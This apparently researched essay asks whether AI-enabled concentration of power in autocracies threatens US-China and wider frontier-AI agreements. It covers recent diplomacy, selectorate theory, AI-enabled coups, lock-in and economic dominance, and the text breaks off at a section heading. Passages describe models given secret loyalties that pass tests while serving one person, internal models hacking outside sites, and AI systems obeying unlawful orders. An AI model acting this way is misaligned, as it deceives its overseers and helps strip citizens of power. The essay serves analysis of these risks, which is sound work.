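# Whether AI-enabled concentration of power in authoritarian states threatens international governance of frontier AI

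## What the question means and which AI agreements exist

International governance of frontier AI means rules that several governments jointly accept for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Companies in the United States and China build most of those systems, so an agreement that left out either country would do little to limit them. Proposals range from shared testing standards to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Every proposal depends on governments keeping their word for years, and researchers disagree about how much that depends on how they rule at home.

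Suppose two governments agree that for ten years nobody on their territory may train an AI system with more than a fixed amount of compute (the chips and data centres on which AI runs). Each admits the other's inspectors. In the fourth year, the president of one country postpones an election, replaces the judges who object and places the national AI companies under an office that answers to the president alone. The treaty text has not changed and the inspectors still have their passes. But the other government now has to judge whether it can still trust the promise, and what the president might do with an AI industry that no court or legislature can investigate.

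The question combines two claims. One is that the agreement has become unreliable. The legislature can no longer refuse to fund a secret training run, and there is no newspaper left to which an engineer could report it. The president's promise may no longer be a credible commitment, one that others can believe because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Whether it is still credible depends on how much of the penalty for cheating came from inside the country and how much came from verification, the inspection and monitoring by which the parties check on each other.

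The other claim is that the agreement has become catastrophic because it now helps a few people take and hold power. The fear is entrenchment, where those in power can no longer be removed or made to change course. At the extreme, a ruler with exclusive access to very advanced AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to defeat or dominate everyone else.

Either claim could be true without the other. The president might cheat, the inspectors might notice, and the treaty might collapse, returning both countries to the race they were in before they signed. The president would then be an unreliable partner, but the result would not be a catastrophe. Or the president might keep every clause because the treaty suits a ruler who wants no rivals: private firms at home may not build powerful systems, foreign governments have promised not to, and the inspection records list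 every large cluster of chips in the country. That government would still be dangerous. The history of treaty-keeping therefore cannot settle the second claim, nor can evidence about AI and repression settle the first.

### Kinds of regime

Concentration of power is a shift of control over a state, or over the world, to a much smaller group of people. It can happen overnight, as in an AI-enabled coup, where a small group seizes power illegitimately using AI instead of human supporters. It can also happen over a decade, through steps that each look lawful.

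An authoritarian state, or autocracy, is one whose rulers face weak legal limits and whose citizens cannot remove them through free and fair elections. In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999), the political scientist Barbara Geddes sorted autocracies by whether a party, an army or one person controls the main decisions. In the last kind, called a personalist regime, no party or army leadership can overrule the leader. A stable autocracy has settled ways of making policy and choosing leaders that outlast any one leader. China has long been the standard example of durable party rule, but the end of presidential term limits in 2018, under Xi Jinping, moved it some way towards personalist rule, though scholars dispute how far.

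Democratic backsliding occurs when an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts, the press and other limits on its power. Hungary after 2010 is the usual example. A backsliding democracy is not yet an autocracy and may never become one. Elections can still take power away from a governing party in the United States, where President Donald Trump's Republican Party lost the midterm elections of November 2026, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

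A change of regime during a treaty may cause more difficulty than any fixed type of regime, because the other side has already agreed to the terms. This argument still needs support from the historical record. Negotiators facing a stable autocracy know from the start that no free press will expose cheating, so they can ask for stricter inspections. With a personalist regime, they have one leader's promise, which that leader may keep only while it serves their interests, and a successor may not feel bound by it. Negotiators facing a healthy democracy might accept lighter inspections because they count on opposition parties and journalists to help expose cheating. If that democracy then backslides, this scrutiny stops partway through the agreement.

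Current diplomacy depends heavily on individual leaders. Ng reports that when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, he assured him that there would never be a problem "As long as you and I are in charge". A ten-year limit on AI would need a firmer basis than a personal assurance.

### Why the United States and China matter most

American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading AI chips, and the US government decides which of them Chinese buyers may have. In November 2026 the best chip available to China under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that Chinese firms were ordering few H200s while they built up their own chip industry, which was "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending the restrictions, so his estimate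 deserves some caution. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power.

AI data centres are also unevenly distributed between countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) puts the American share of computing performance in its data set of large AI clusters at about three quarters as of March 2025, and the Chinese share at about 15%. No third country came close. These figures are rough because the data set covered only a minority of the world's capacity.

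The leading AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American. Chinese companies have specialised in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one such model, in July 2026. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover nearly all the firms at the frontier, although the two governments could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

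Control over frontier AI is already concentrated, whatever happens to either country's constitution. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) observes that a small number of private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. States still have strong powers over those companies, and the US government has begun to use them. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank in Washington, argues in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the Trump administration has created a secret licensing system for frontier models in all but name. Officials used export controls to keep two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks. The administration has not published the framework behind such decisions, despite demands from Congress and lawsuits to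 compel its release. There may be good security reasons for such powers, but a future president without checks would also want them.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

No agreement between the two governments limits what AI either may build. As of December 2026, they have a forum for talks and an emergency communication line, both a few months old.

US and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Xi made a state visit to Washington, where he and Trump agreed to make the dialogue regular. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026),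 describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue is broader than its title suggests. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), matches the American one on substance but uses the term "AI".

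The terms lack detail. The fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. It was also unclear what notice each side would owe the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. As of mid-November, neither government had made public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government that knew of a dangerous escape by one of its own country's models and did not report it would not break any published term.

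Before the summit, the Center for American Progress had suggested a longer list: an emergency line, a standing working group, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a joint commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control, and a statement by both presidents about the risk of losing that control. The published AI terms include the emergency line and something like the working group. The missing definition is a loss, since a post from Chinese state television had also proposed separating genuine threats from technological competition. Without that distinction, each government can treat the other's safety proposals as trade policy. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the working groups important because they might keep disputes from escalating, even though the summit brought no major breakthrough.

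The two governments also want different things from the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", in a post that Stan quotes. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). American companies are ahead, so a common limit would probably bind them first, and the Chinese government risks little by asking for one. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the autocracy is more willing than the democracy to accept global rules.

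Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The meeting, on 19 November, lasted about an hour. Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

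Trump and Xi made one new commitment in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. This is far broader and much vaguer than the 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden, which affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nobody has defined "major" and neither government has explained how the pledge will work. It is hard to see how either could check the other's compliance from outside. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

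### What the companies have proposed and signed

The push for actual limits in 2026 came largely from inside the AI companies. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked third-party sites. Both paused training on their new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI would do more and more of the work of building its successors, making progress too fast for anyone to understand or control the result. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

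The Center for American Progress also quotes Anthropic's call for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" and cites OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote of coordinating to slow down future development as needed. By mid-September the leaders of those companies and others had made further commitments, which Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treats as a proposed slowdown. None of this set a limit, since the letter left the mechanism undefined and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic adopted a formal pause.

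Bessent gave the government's answer on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is the unreliability claim in everyday language. The Center for American Progress replies that a deal needs no mutual trust, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China would threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, which gives the party its own reason to cooperate. The argument is plausible for accidents but weaker against the catastrophe claim, since a ruler can fear uncontrolled AI and still very much want controlled AI.

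On 29 September some 20 technology executives and investors met Trump at the White House, where he and the companies' executives signed a voluntary commitment. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical account, describes a "morally binding" text that encourages companies to put controls on models during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said would be each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not name any.

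The White House text is a weak check on the companies and no check on a government, because it contains no duty that a court, a legislature or a foreign state could enforce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which they intend to launch by early 2027. Görgen reports that nobody yet knows how that body would relate to the White House text.

### Wider agreements

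The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has produced a legally binding treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments began signing it in September 2024. Of the agreements here, it comes closest to addressing the catastrophe claim because it requires parties to take measures to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and judicial independence.

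The exceptions are wide, however. The convention does not cover national defence, lets parties exclude activities that protect national security, and mostly exempts research on systems not yet in use, which would include much of the work on a frontier model before release. Parties report on their own compliance to a conference of the other parties, so a government that was dismantling its courts would be reporting on itself. Any party can leave on about three months' notice. The United States signed in 2024, but signing without ratifying does not oblige a state to apply the treaty, and China took no part in the negotiations.

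The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 has a narrower aim and no legal force. Its text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), starts from the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promise shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint by the French safety group CeSIA that the document is too weak. The complaint seems fair, because the document sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

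Limited membership is a problem for nearly all such efforts. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven G7 members were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred other states were party to none. China has its own forum, the new World AI Cooperation Organization, where Xi called in the opening speech for AI that stays "always under human control".

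On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the appeal in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres cannot bind any state to accept such a framework, and it would need American and Chinese consent to cover most frontier AI companies. Four days before his request, Trump had rejected global regulation while in Shenzhen.

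## How AI could let a ruler keep power with fewer supporters

Every ruler needs other people's cooperation. The president in the earlier example, who postponed an election and replaced the judges, needed election officials to stand down, police to clear the streets and soldiers to stay in their barracks. Any of them could have refused. Taxpayers can also resist, though more slowly, by striking, hiding income or moving abroad. AI could let a ruler depend on fewer people if it can do the work of those who might refuse.

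*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) treats this dependence as a large part of why states serve their citizens. It links universal schooling and broad political participation to the state's need for capable, willing people, and notes that even totalitarian states need humans to staff the security services. An online essay, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, recounts a common military version of the argument. In this version, armoured horsemen needed long training, which autocracies could provide more easily than democracies. Guns then shifted the advantage back to large numbers of ordinary men, and a knight in a castle could no longer count on putting down a peasant revolt. Hitler and Stalin both fielded mass armies, however, so needing many soldiers does not make a state democratic, though it does give many people a chance to disobey.

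### The supporters a ruler has to satisfy

Selectorate theory is a formal account of whom a ruler must keep happy. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) describes every political system by the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with some chance of a say in who rules. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, all adults could vote, so the selectorate was large, but the winning coalition was tiny, consisting of the Republican Guard and Saddam's own clan.

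A ruler can reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts, bribes and protection from the law, or with public goods, such as security and schools, which benefit everyone. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002), by the same four political scientists, gives the example of a leader with $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the leader needs ten supporters, each can have $100 in private goods and will prefer that to the public good. If the leader needs 100, each can have only $10 in private goods and will prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each.

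Loyalty depends on the number of people in the winning coalition (W) and the number in the selectorate (S). Supporters who help a challenger take over may lose their place, because the new leader can choose others. In the model, their chance of keeping it is W/S. When that fraction is small, defecting is risky, so the incumbent can spend less to keep supporters loyal.

Now suppose a ruler needs 100 supporters out of a selectorate of 1,000: 50 army officers, 30 police commanders and 20 senior officials. With that many supporters, the ruler does best by providing the public good. AI systems then take over the work of the officers and police commanders, leaving only the 20 officials to satisfy. Ignoring the cost of the systems, each official could now receive $50, so the ruler can stop providing the public good and pay them directly instead. Their chance of being among a successor's supporters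 has also fallen from one in ten to one in fifty, which makes them more loyal.

The result changes if automation shrinks the selectorate as well. If only 40 people in the country can run the new systems and the ruler needs 20 of them, a defector has a one in two chance of a place in the successor's coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues associate small coalitions within small selectorates with monarchies and military juntas, where loyalty is weak. A ruler who has automated the army but depends on a few irreplaceable engineers might therefore be easier to overthrow until AI can also do the engineers' work.

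*Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a review of the theory's use for autocracies, questions whether the two groups mean much where no formal institutions govern how power changes hands, and whether anyone can measure their size. The 2001 article's index of coalition size illustrates the measurement problem, because it gives the same score, 0.75, to Gorbachev's Soviet Union in 1990, Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore, India and the United States before Ulysses S. Grant. The example above can show the direction of an effect, but not how many officers a real ruler could do without.

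Evidence from existing dictatorships suggests that insiders constrain rulers. According to an essay in Fortune (2026), opening the economy, a policy meant to weaken authoritarian rule, has sometimes made it more violent because party officials and military officers fear losing influence to newcomers, such as a rising business class. A dictator who alienates strong insiders risks a coup. In those cases, the constraint did not help ordinary citizens. A dictator who no longer needed these insiders because of AI might rule more mildly or far more harshly, and few people could do anything about it.

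### How AI could replace human support

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to advanced AI in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They consider systems that outperform human experts at most of the work of armies, governments and AI companies. They argue that such systems would make coups easier through workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

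A ruler could gain a loyal AI workforce without anyone planning a coup. A ministry or an army might replace staff with AI because the systems are cheaper and faster, or because a rival is doing the same. Somebody then has to decide whose instructions the systems follow. If they always obey the head of state, even when the orders are unlawful, each replacement removes a person who could have refused, resigned or talked to a journalist. Eventually too few staff remain to stop an illegal order, and the leader may realize this before anyone else does.

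Replacing a ruler's supporters with AI would require systems much more capable than today's. Current AI agents can draft documents, search records and handle a growing share of routine office work, but they cannot run a ministry for months without people correcting them. Robots are further behind, and nobody has machines that could police a hostile city or keep an army supplied without human crews.

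Automation does not have to favour the ruler or make dictatorship inevitable. Developers could train military and government systems to refuse unlawful orders, and a system that always refused would be a better safeguard than a conscript who might obey out of fear. But the power to refuse would then shift from thousands of soldiers to the much smaller group that trains the systems and can retrain them.

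An AI model's loyalty could also be secret. An AI company's chief executive, or someone else with deep access to its systems, might arrange for a model to behave normally in tests but serve that person's interests at important moments. If the company used the model to help build later ones, they could inherit the loyalty and carry it into the government agencies and armed forces that bought them. The danger therefore extends to people who hold no public office. At present a plotter would have to hide the plan from many colleagues, any of whom might notice something odd, but that protection weakens as AI takes over more of the development work. Hiding a simple behaviour in a model may not require much more than current technology, but a model would need to be far more capable to secretly pursue one person's interests sensibly for years, in situations nobody foresaw.

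The remaining danger is that a few people might have sole use of the best AI for designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computer networks. Davidson and colleagues expect the gap between the leading developer and its rivals to widen once AI can do AI research itself. Change could be very rapid at that stage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total amount of AI thinking is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total, so research effort would suddenly grow much faster than it ever has when the two become comparable. It forecasts a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

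That progress would be uneven, according to the same paper, because mathematics and computer science would speed up more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. A small group might therefore gain a large lead in hacking well before it gained one in weapons, which need test ranges and factories. A rival developer a few months behind would also end the monopoly. Governments can restrict who uses a frontier model, as US officials did with Mythos and Fable, but giving one person sole use of a model would be a far greater restriction than delaying a sale.

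### From a military coup to backsliding in office

A traditional military coup can succeed with a few battalions if the rest of the army stays out of the way. The plotters' main problem is recruitment, since any officer they approach might report them. Davidson and colleagues argue that autonomous military systems would ease this problem, because plotters who controlled them would need few human accomplices. They might gain control through a flawed chain of command, by hacking the systems, or because the systems had been secretly designed to obey them. But the systems would have to be numerous and capable enough to seize the centres of government and hold off all opposition, and no country has automated that much of its armed forces.

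A group with exclusive access to advanced AI might instead build its own force, using AI to design drones or robots and run the factories that make them. This is harder to hide because factories need land, power and materials, and a government that saw a private army forming would have strong reason to intervene. The plan works only if the group builds its force so quickly, or has such strong political protection, that the state reacts too late.

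Democratic backsliding led by a sitting leader requires less of AI than other routes to concentrated power, because the leader already controls the government agencies. The leader replaces independent officials with AI on grounds of efficiency. The leader also uses AI systems that the opposition lacks to find weak points in the constitution and identify which voters to frighten and which judges to court. Other systems track critics and journalists. Elections still take place, but the opposition has less and less chance of winning them. Because each step looks lawful, soldiers and officials never face an obvious moment when they must choose sides.

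A ruler could begin much of this with current models, using human loyalists for whatever AI cannot do. Because loyalists can do some of the work themselves, it is hard to say how much AI would add. Hungary's government, for example, weakened its courts and press after 2010 without AI. AI would make the difference later, when a government that had lost its officials' support could govern without them.

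### Losing influence without a coup

The scenarios above all involve someone seizing power, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a "gradual disempowerment" that does not require this. In their scenario, companies and governments adopt AI because it does the job better, human work becomes less important to the economy, and states slowly lose their reasons to respond to citizens. Von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* argues that modern democracy grew out of unusual conditions that may not last.

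The usual comparison is with rentier states, which are funded by oil or other resource income and have little need to tax their people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that a state funded by taxes from AI would likewise lose its incentive to look after its citizens. It overstates the comparison by describing most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, since the Saudi and Omani governments spend heavily on their populations. Kulveit and colleagues argue more carefully that oil money lets the state buy the loyalty of important groups such as the army, while people who pay no tax take less part in politics.

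Norway complicates the argument, because it had strong democratic institutions before it had oil and kept them afterwards. Rich democracies also support millions of people who neither fight nor pay much tax. Voting rights, family ties and ordinary decency evidently help protect such people. It is less clear whether they would still do so if most of the population were in that position and the government could ignore a general strike.

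Gradual disempowerment calls for a different response than an AI-enabled coup, because it has no plotters to catch. But it could make a coup easier, because a public that has already lost its economic leverage is less able to resist one.

### How power could last once someone had taken it

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask why dictatorships have always ended, and whether the causes would survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They discuss foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and internal rebellion.

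Rebellions succeed either because the regime's supporters turn against it or stand aside, or because the rebels are strong enough to defeat those supporters even when they stay united. If loyal AI systems did the work of the army and the police, the regime would have no supporters left who could abandon it. It could then make itself so much stronger than its people that no uprising could win.

Surveillance would make organising harder still. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case of one AI system watching each person all the time. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or some $88,000 per person per year, far more than any large country could afford. But they report that the price of computing has historically fallen between six-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the yearly cost per person would fall to between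 about $300 and $15,000 after ten years. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant regime would need to watch everyone this closely. It could concentrate on preventing anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power. It might not even censor ideas, because discontent would no longer threaten it.

Researchers have measured how current surveillance AI affects protest, but only in states where humans still make the arrests. Fully automated repression would need robots as well as software. Even with both, ruling people would be harder than watching them, because a hostile population can sabotage power lines, refuse to work and hide fighters. An automated regime would be safe from these tactics only if it no longer needed the people's work and could guard everything it did need.

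Death is the other major problem for dictators. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to replace Egypt's many gods with one, but the old religion gradually returned after he died. Researchers disagree about how much succession matters. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would hold power only four years longer without ageing.

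Sandberg's figure offers limited reassurance, because ending ageing would extend a dictator's rule much more if AI also prevented overthrow. It would add little today because most dictators fall for some other reason first. Suppose a dictator has a 7% chance of being overthrown each year and a 3% chance of dying from ageing. The expected time in power is 1/0.10, or ten years. Ending ageing would raise it to 1/0.07, or about 14 years, which is close to Sandberg's result. If AI prevented overthrow but ageing continued, it would be 1/0.03, or about 33 years. With neither risk, the dictator could stay in power indefinitely.

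A regime could also outlast its founder without any medical advance. AI systems that carried the founder's goals would not age, and copies kept in many places would survive the loss of any one building. To stop the goals from changing, the regime could regularly restore its systems to a tested version, have several copies vote on each important decision, or have trusted systems check those that had learned new things. As a last resort, it could forbid any philosophical inquiry or new technology that might raise awkward questions.

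Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that goals can be stored than that AI can be made to follow them. They know of no decisive objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every way a system's goals might shift. The plan also depends on solving alignment, which means making AI reliably do what its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think alignment would be easier for a regime without competitors, because it could use slow and expensive methods. If alignment failed, the ruler would probably lose power to the AI, which would also be bad for everyone else.

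The strongest claim in *AGI and Lock-in* is that such an institution could feasibly last for millions of years, perhaps trillions, but the paper says little about how likely this is. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this century may be the most important in history, admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that lock-in was a weak part of his case and that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* appeared later, grew partly out of notes he had relied on, and fills in much of the technical argument. The longer time spans hardly matter for international agreements, because a regime that nobody could remove for 40 years would outlast most treaties.

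A more important limit is that the million-year claim assumes an institution that already dominates the world economically and militarily. A dictator who controlled only one country would still have foreign enemies, and foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Other countries could also weaken the regime by example. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

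### From one country to the rest of the world

A country with much better AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage militarily, by developing weapons that its rivals could not match or by disabling their defences through cyberattacks. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores how a country could instead become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule.

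Economies have recently grown at fairly steady percentage rates. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow by 2% a year, it stays eight times as large. AGI might change this because a country could use its output to build more AI workers and robots, which would in turn produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. In the essay's simple model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches size Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) after t years, where k is a constant. Its percentage growth rate is k times its current size, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate.

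If two countries do not trade and their economies start at sizes 2 and 1, with k at 0.01, the larger is three times the size of the smaller after 25 years. It is six times as large after 40 years and about 51 times as large after 49. The formula makes the larger economy infinite in year 50, which is impossible, so the model can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth. The essay also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

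Trade weakens the argument that one country could outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade grow together as one bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries would outgrow it if they all traded with one another. A single country would need more than half of world output to pull away. Forethought thinks this is possible, since Britain's share grew eight-fold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. However, one precedent is weak evidence. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so a bloc could reach the threshold more easily than a single country.

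No country is self-sufficient either. The most advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, and a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third of its previous level. But according to the essay, a leading country growing fast enough would soon recover, and could avoid most of the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually.

Forethought is most convinced by the objection that others would copy the leader's technology. Imitating something is easier than inventing it, which helps explain how Japan and China caught up so quickly in the twentieth century. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn most by selling their services abroad, and the new machines would end up in German or Korean plants. To stop this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies badly wanted to make. A LessWrong commenter on *Could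 one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would become rare once AI had replaced the humans who know the secrets. That might be true of software, but it is less convincing for robots and chips, which a foreign buyer can take apart.

This objection also links dominance abroad to power at home. A democracy with competing companies and a free press would struggle to hold its technology back for years, and many of its citizens would object to making the whole world poorer, themselves included, to dominate it. A small group that had seized the state and automated its government might be able to do it. Forethought gives such a coup as one reason a country might try. The other reason it gives is an alliance of democracies trying to outgrow authoritarian states, so a free country could also attempt this.

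A lead in growth might still be temporary, because followers would catch up once the leader ran out of things to invent. Forethought suggests that the leader could make the lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled most of the rest would have an economy that nobody on Earth could match. This step is the most distant, because it needs an industry in space that could build copies of itself.

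The essay deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop the leading country, though they would have good reason to. A nuclear-armed state that saw a rival about to outgrow it permanently could threaten war, or attack the rival's data centres while it still had the means. Economic growth would not remove that threat. The leading country would need a reliable defence against nuclear missiles or a way to disable them before launch, and no country has either.

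## The case that democracies should lead because autocracies cannot be trusted

If one country might pull decisively ahead of the rest, it matters which one. Some influential American AI executives and policy researchers believe it must be a democracy. They want the United States and its allies to secure a lead first and then negotiate with China from that position.

On this view, an autocracy with the most advanced AI might hold power permanently at home and dominate countries that lacked such systems. It could also cheat on an agreement with less risk of exposure than a democracy, since it has no free press, independent courts or opposition parties to reveal a secret project. A treaty between states equally advanced in AI would then restrain only the democracy. A democracy with a large lead could risk signing one, because it would still be ahead if the other side cheated for several months.

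To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a secret training project needs 500 people, and in a democracy each of them independently has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it in any year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 39% in the first year and 78% over three years. If fear of prison in an autocracy cuts each person's chance to one in 20,000, those figures fall to about 2.5% and 7%. But the democracy's advantage depends on how many people the project needs. If AI did most of the work and the democracy needed only 20 people, its chance of exposure would fall to 2% a year, slightly below the autocracy's 2.5% with 500 people.

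Supporters also expect a lead to make the other side more willing to sign an agreement. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI add up to 100, and the Chinese government expects to get 40 if it keeps racing from close behind. It would refuse an agreement worth 30. If the American lead grew until it expected only 10 from racing, the same offer would look attractive.

### Aschenbrenner's version in 2024

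Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made much of this case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that superintelligence might soon follow. He argued that a lead of a year or two could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

Aschenbrenner had little hope for a treaty between close rivals. Each would fear that the other was about to break the limits and race to superintelligence, and a lead of a few months might decide the outcome. He argued that if the United States had a comfortable lead, it could give up some of it to do safety work. Once China's leaders could see that they were going to lose, the United States should offer them a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept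 safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

### Amodei's version in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known recent version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He imagines very advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If one state's military owned such AI and no other state had an equivalent, he cannot see how the others could defend themselves.

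Nuclear weapons might not protect democracies from an autocracy with better AI. Amodei suggests that AI could help an attacker find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. If the takeover happened through surveillance and propaganda, there might never be an obvious moment for a nuclear response. Drones and cyberdefences would help only a country whose AI was about as good as the attacker's. A country that fell behind might never catch up, because each generation of AI helps to build the next.

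A balance of power would not remove Amodei's worry, because several governments could each use AI to repress their own people without any of them conquering the others. His worry differs from an ordinary concern about military security because a treaty that kept the peace between the United States and China could do nothing to stop such repression.

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat because China combines strong AI companies, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second and autocracies that host large data centres but build no frontier models third. AI companies come fourth, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" to say as the chief executive of one.

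He would therefore have democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. He finds autonomous weapons harder to judge, because they have helped to defend Ukraine but might let a handful of people command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

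In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei turned these limits into proposals. Congress would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, and courts or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch" for those used abroad. The government would no longer be allowed to buy Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

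AI companies would face mandatory outside testing, and the government could block models that failed. Amodei also wants companies to divide power internally more than ordinary firms do. He cites as an example Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. In the January essay he suggested that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda. Most of these safeguards are still proposals, whereas the chip controls he supports are already in force. The United States could therefore gain the lead before it has the protections that Amodei thinks a leading democracy needs.

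### When Amodei would accept an agreement with China

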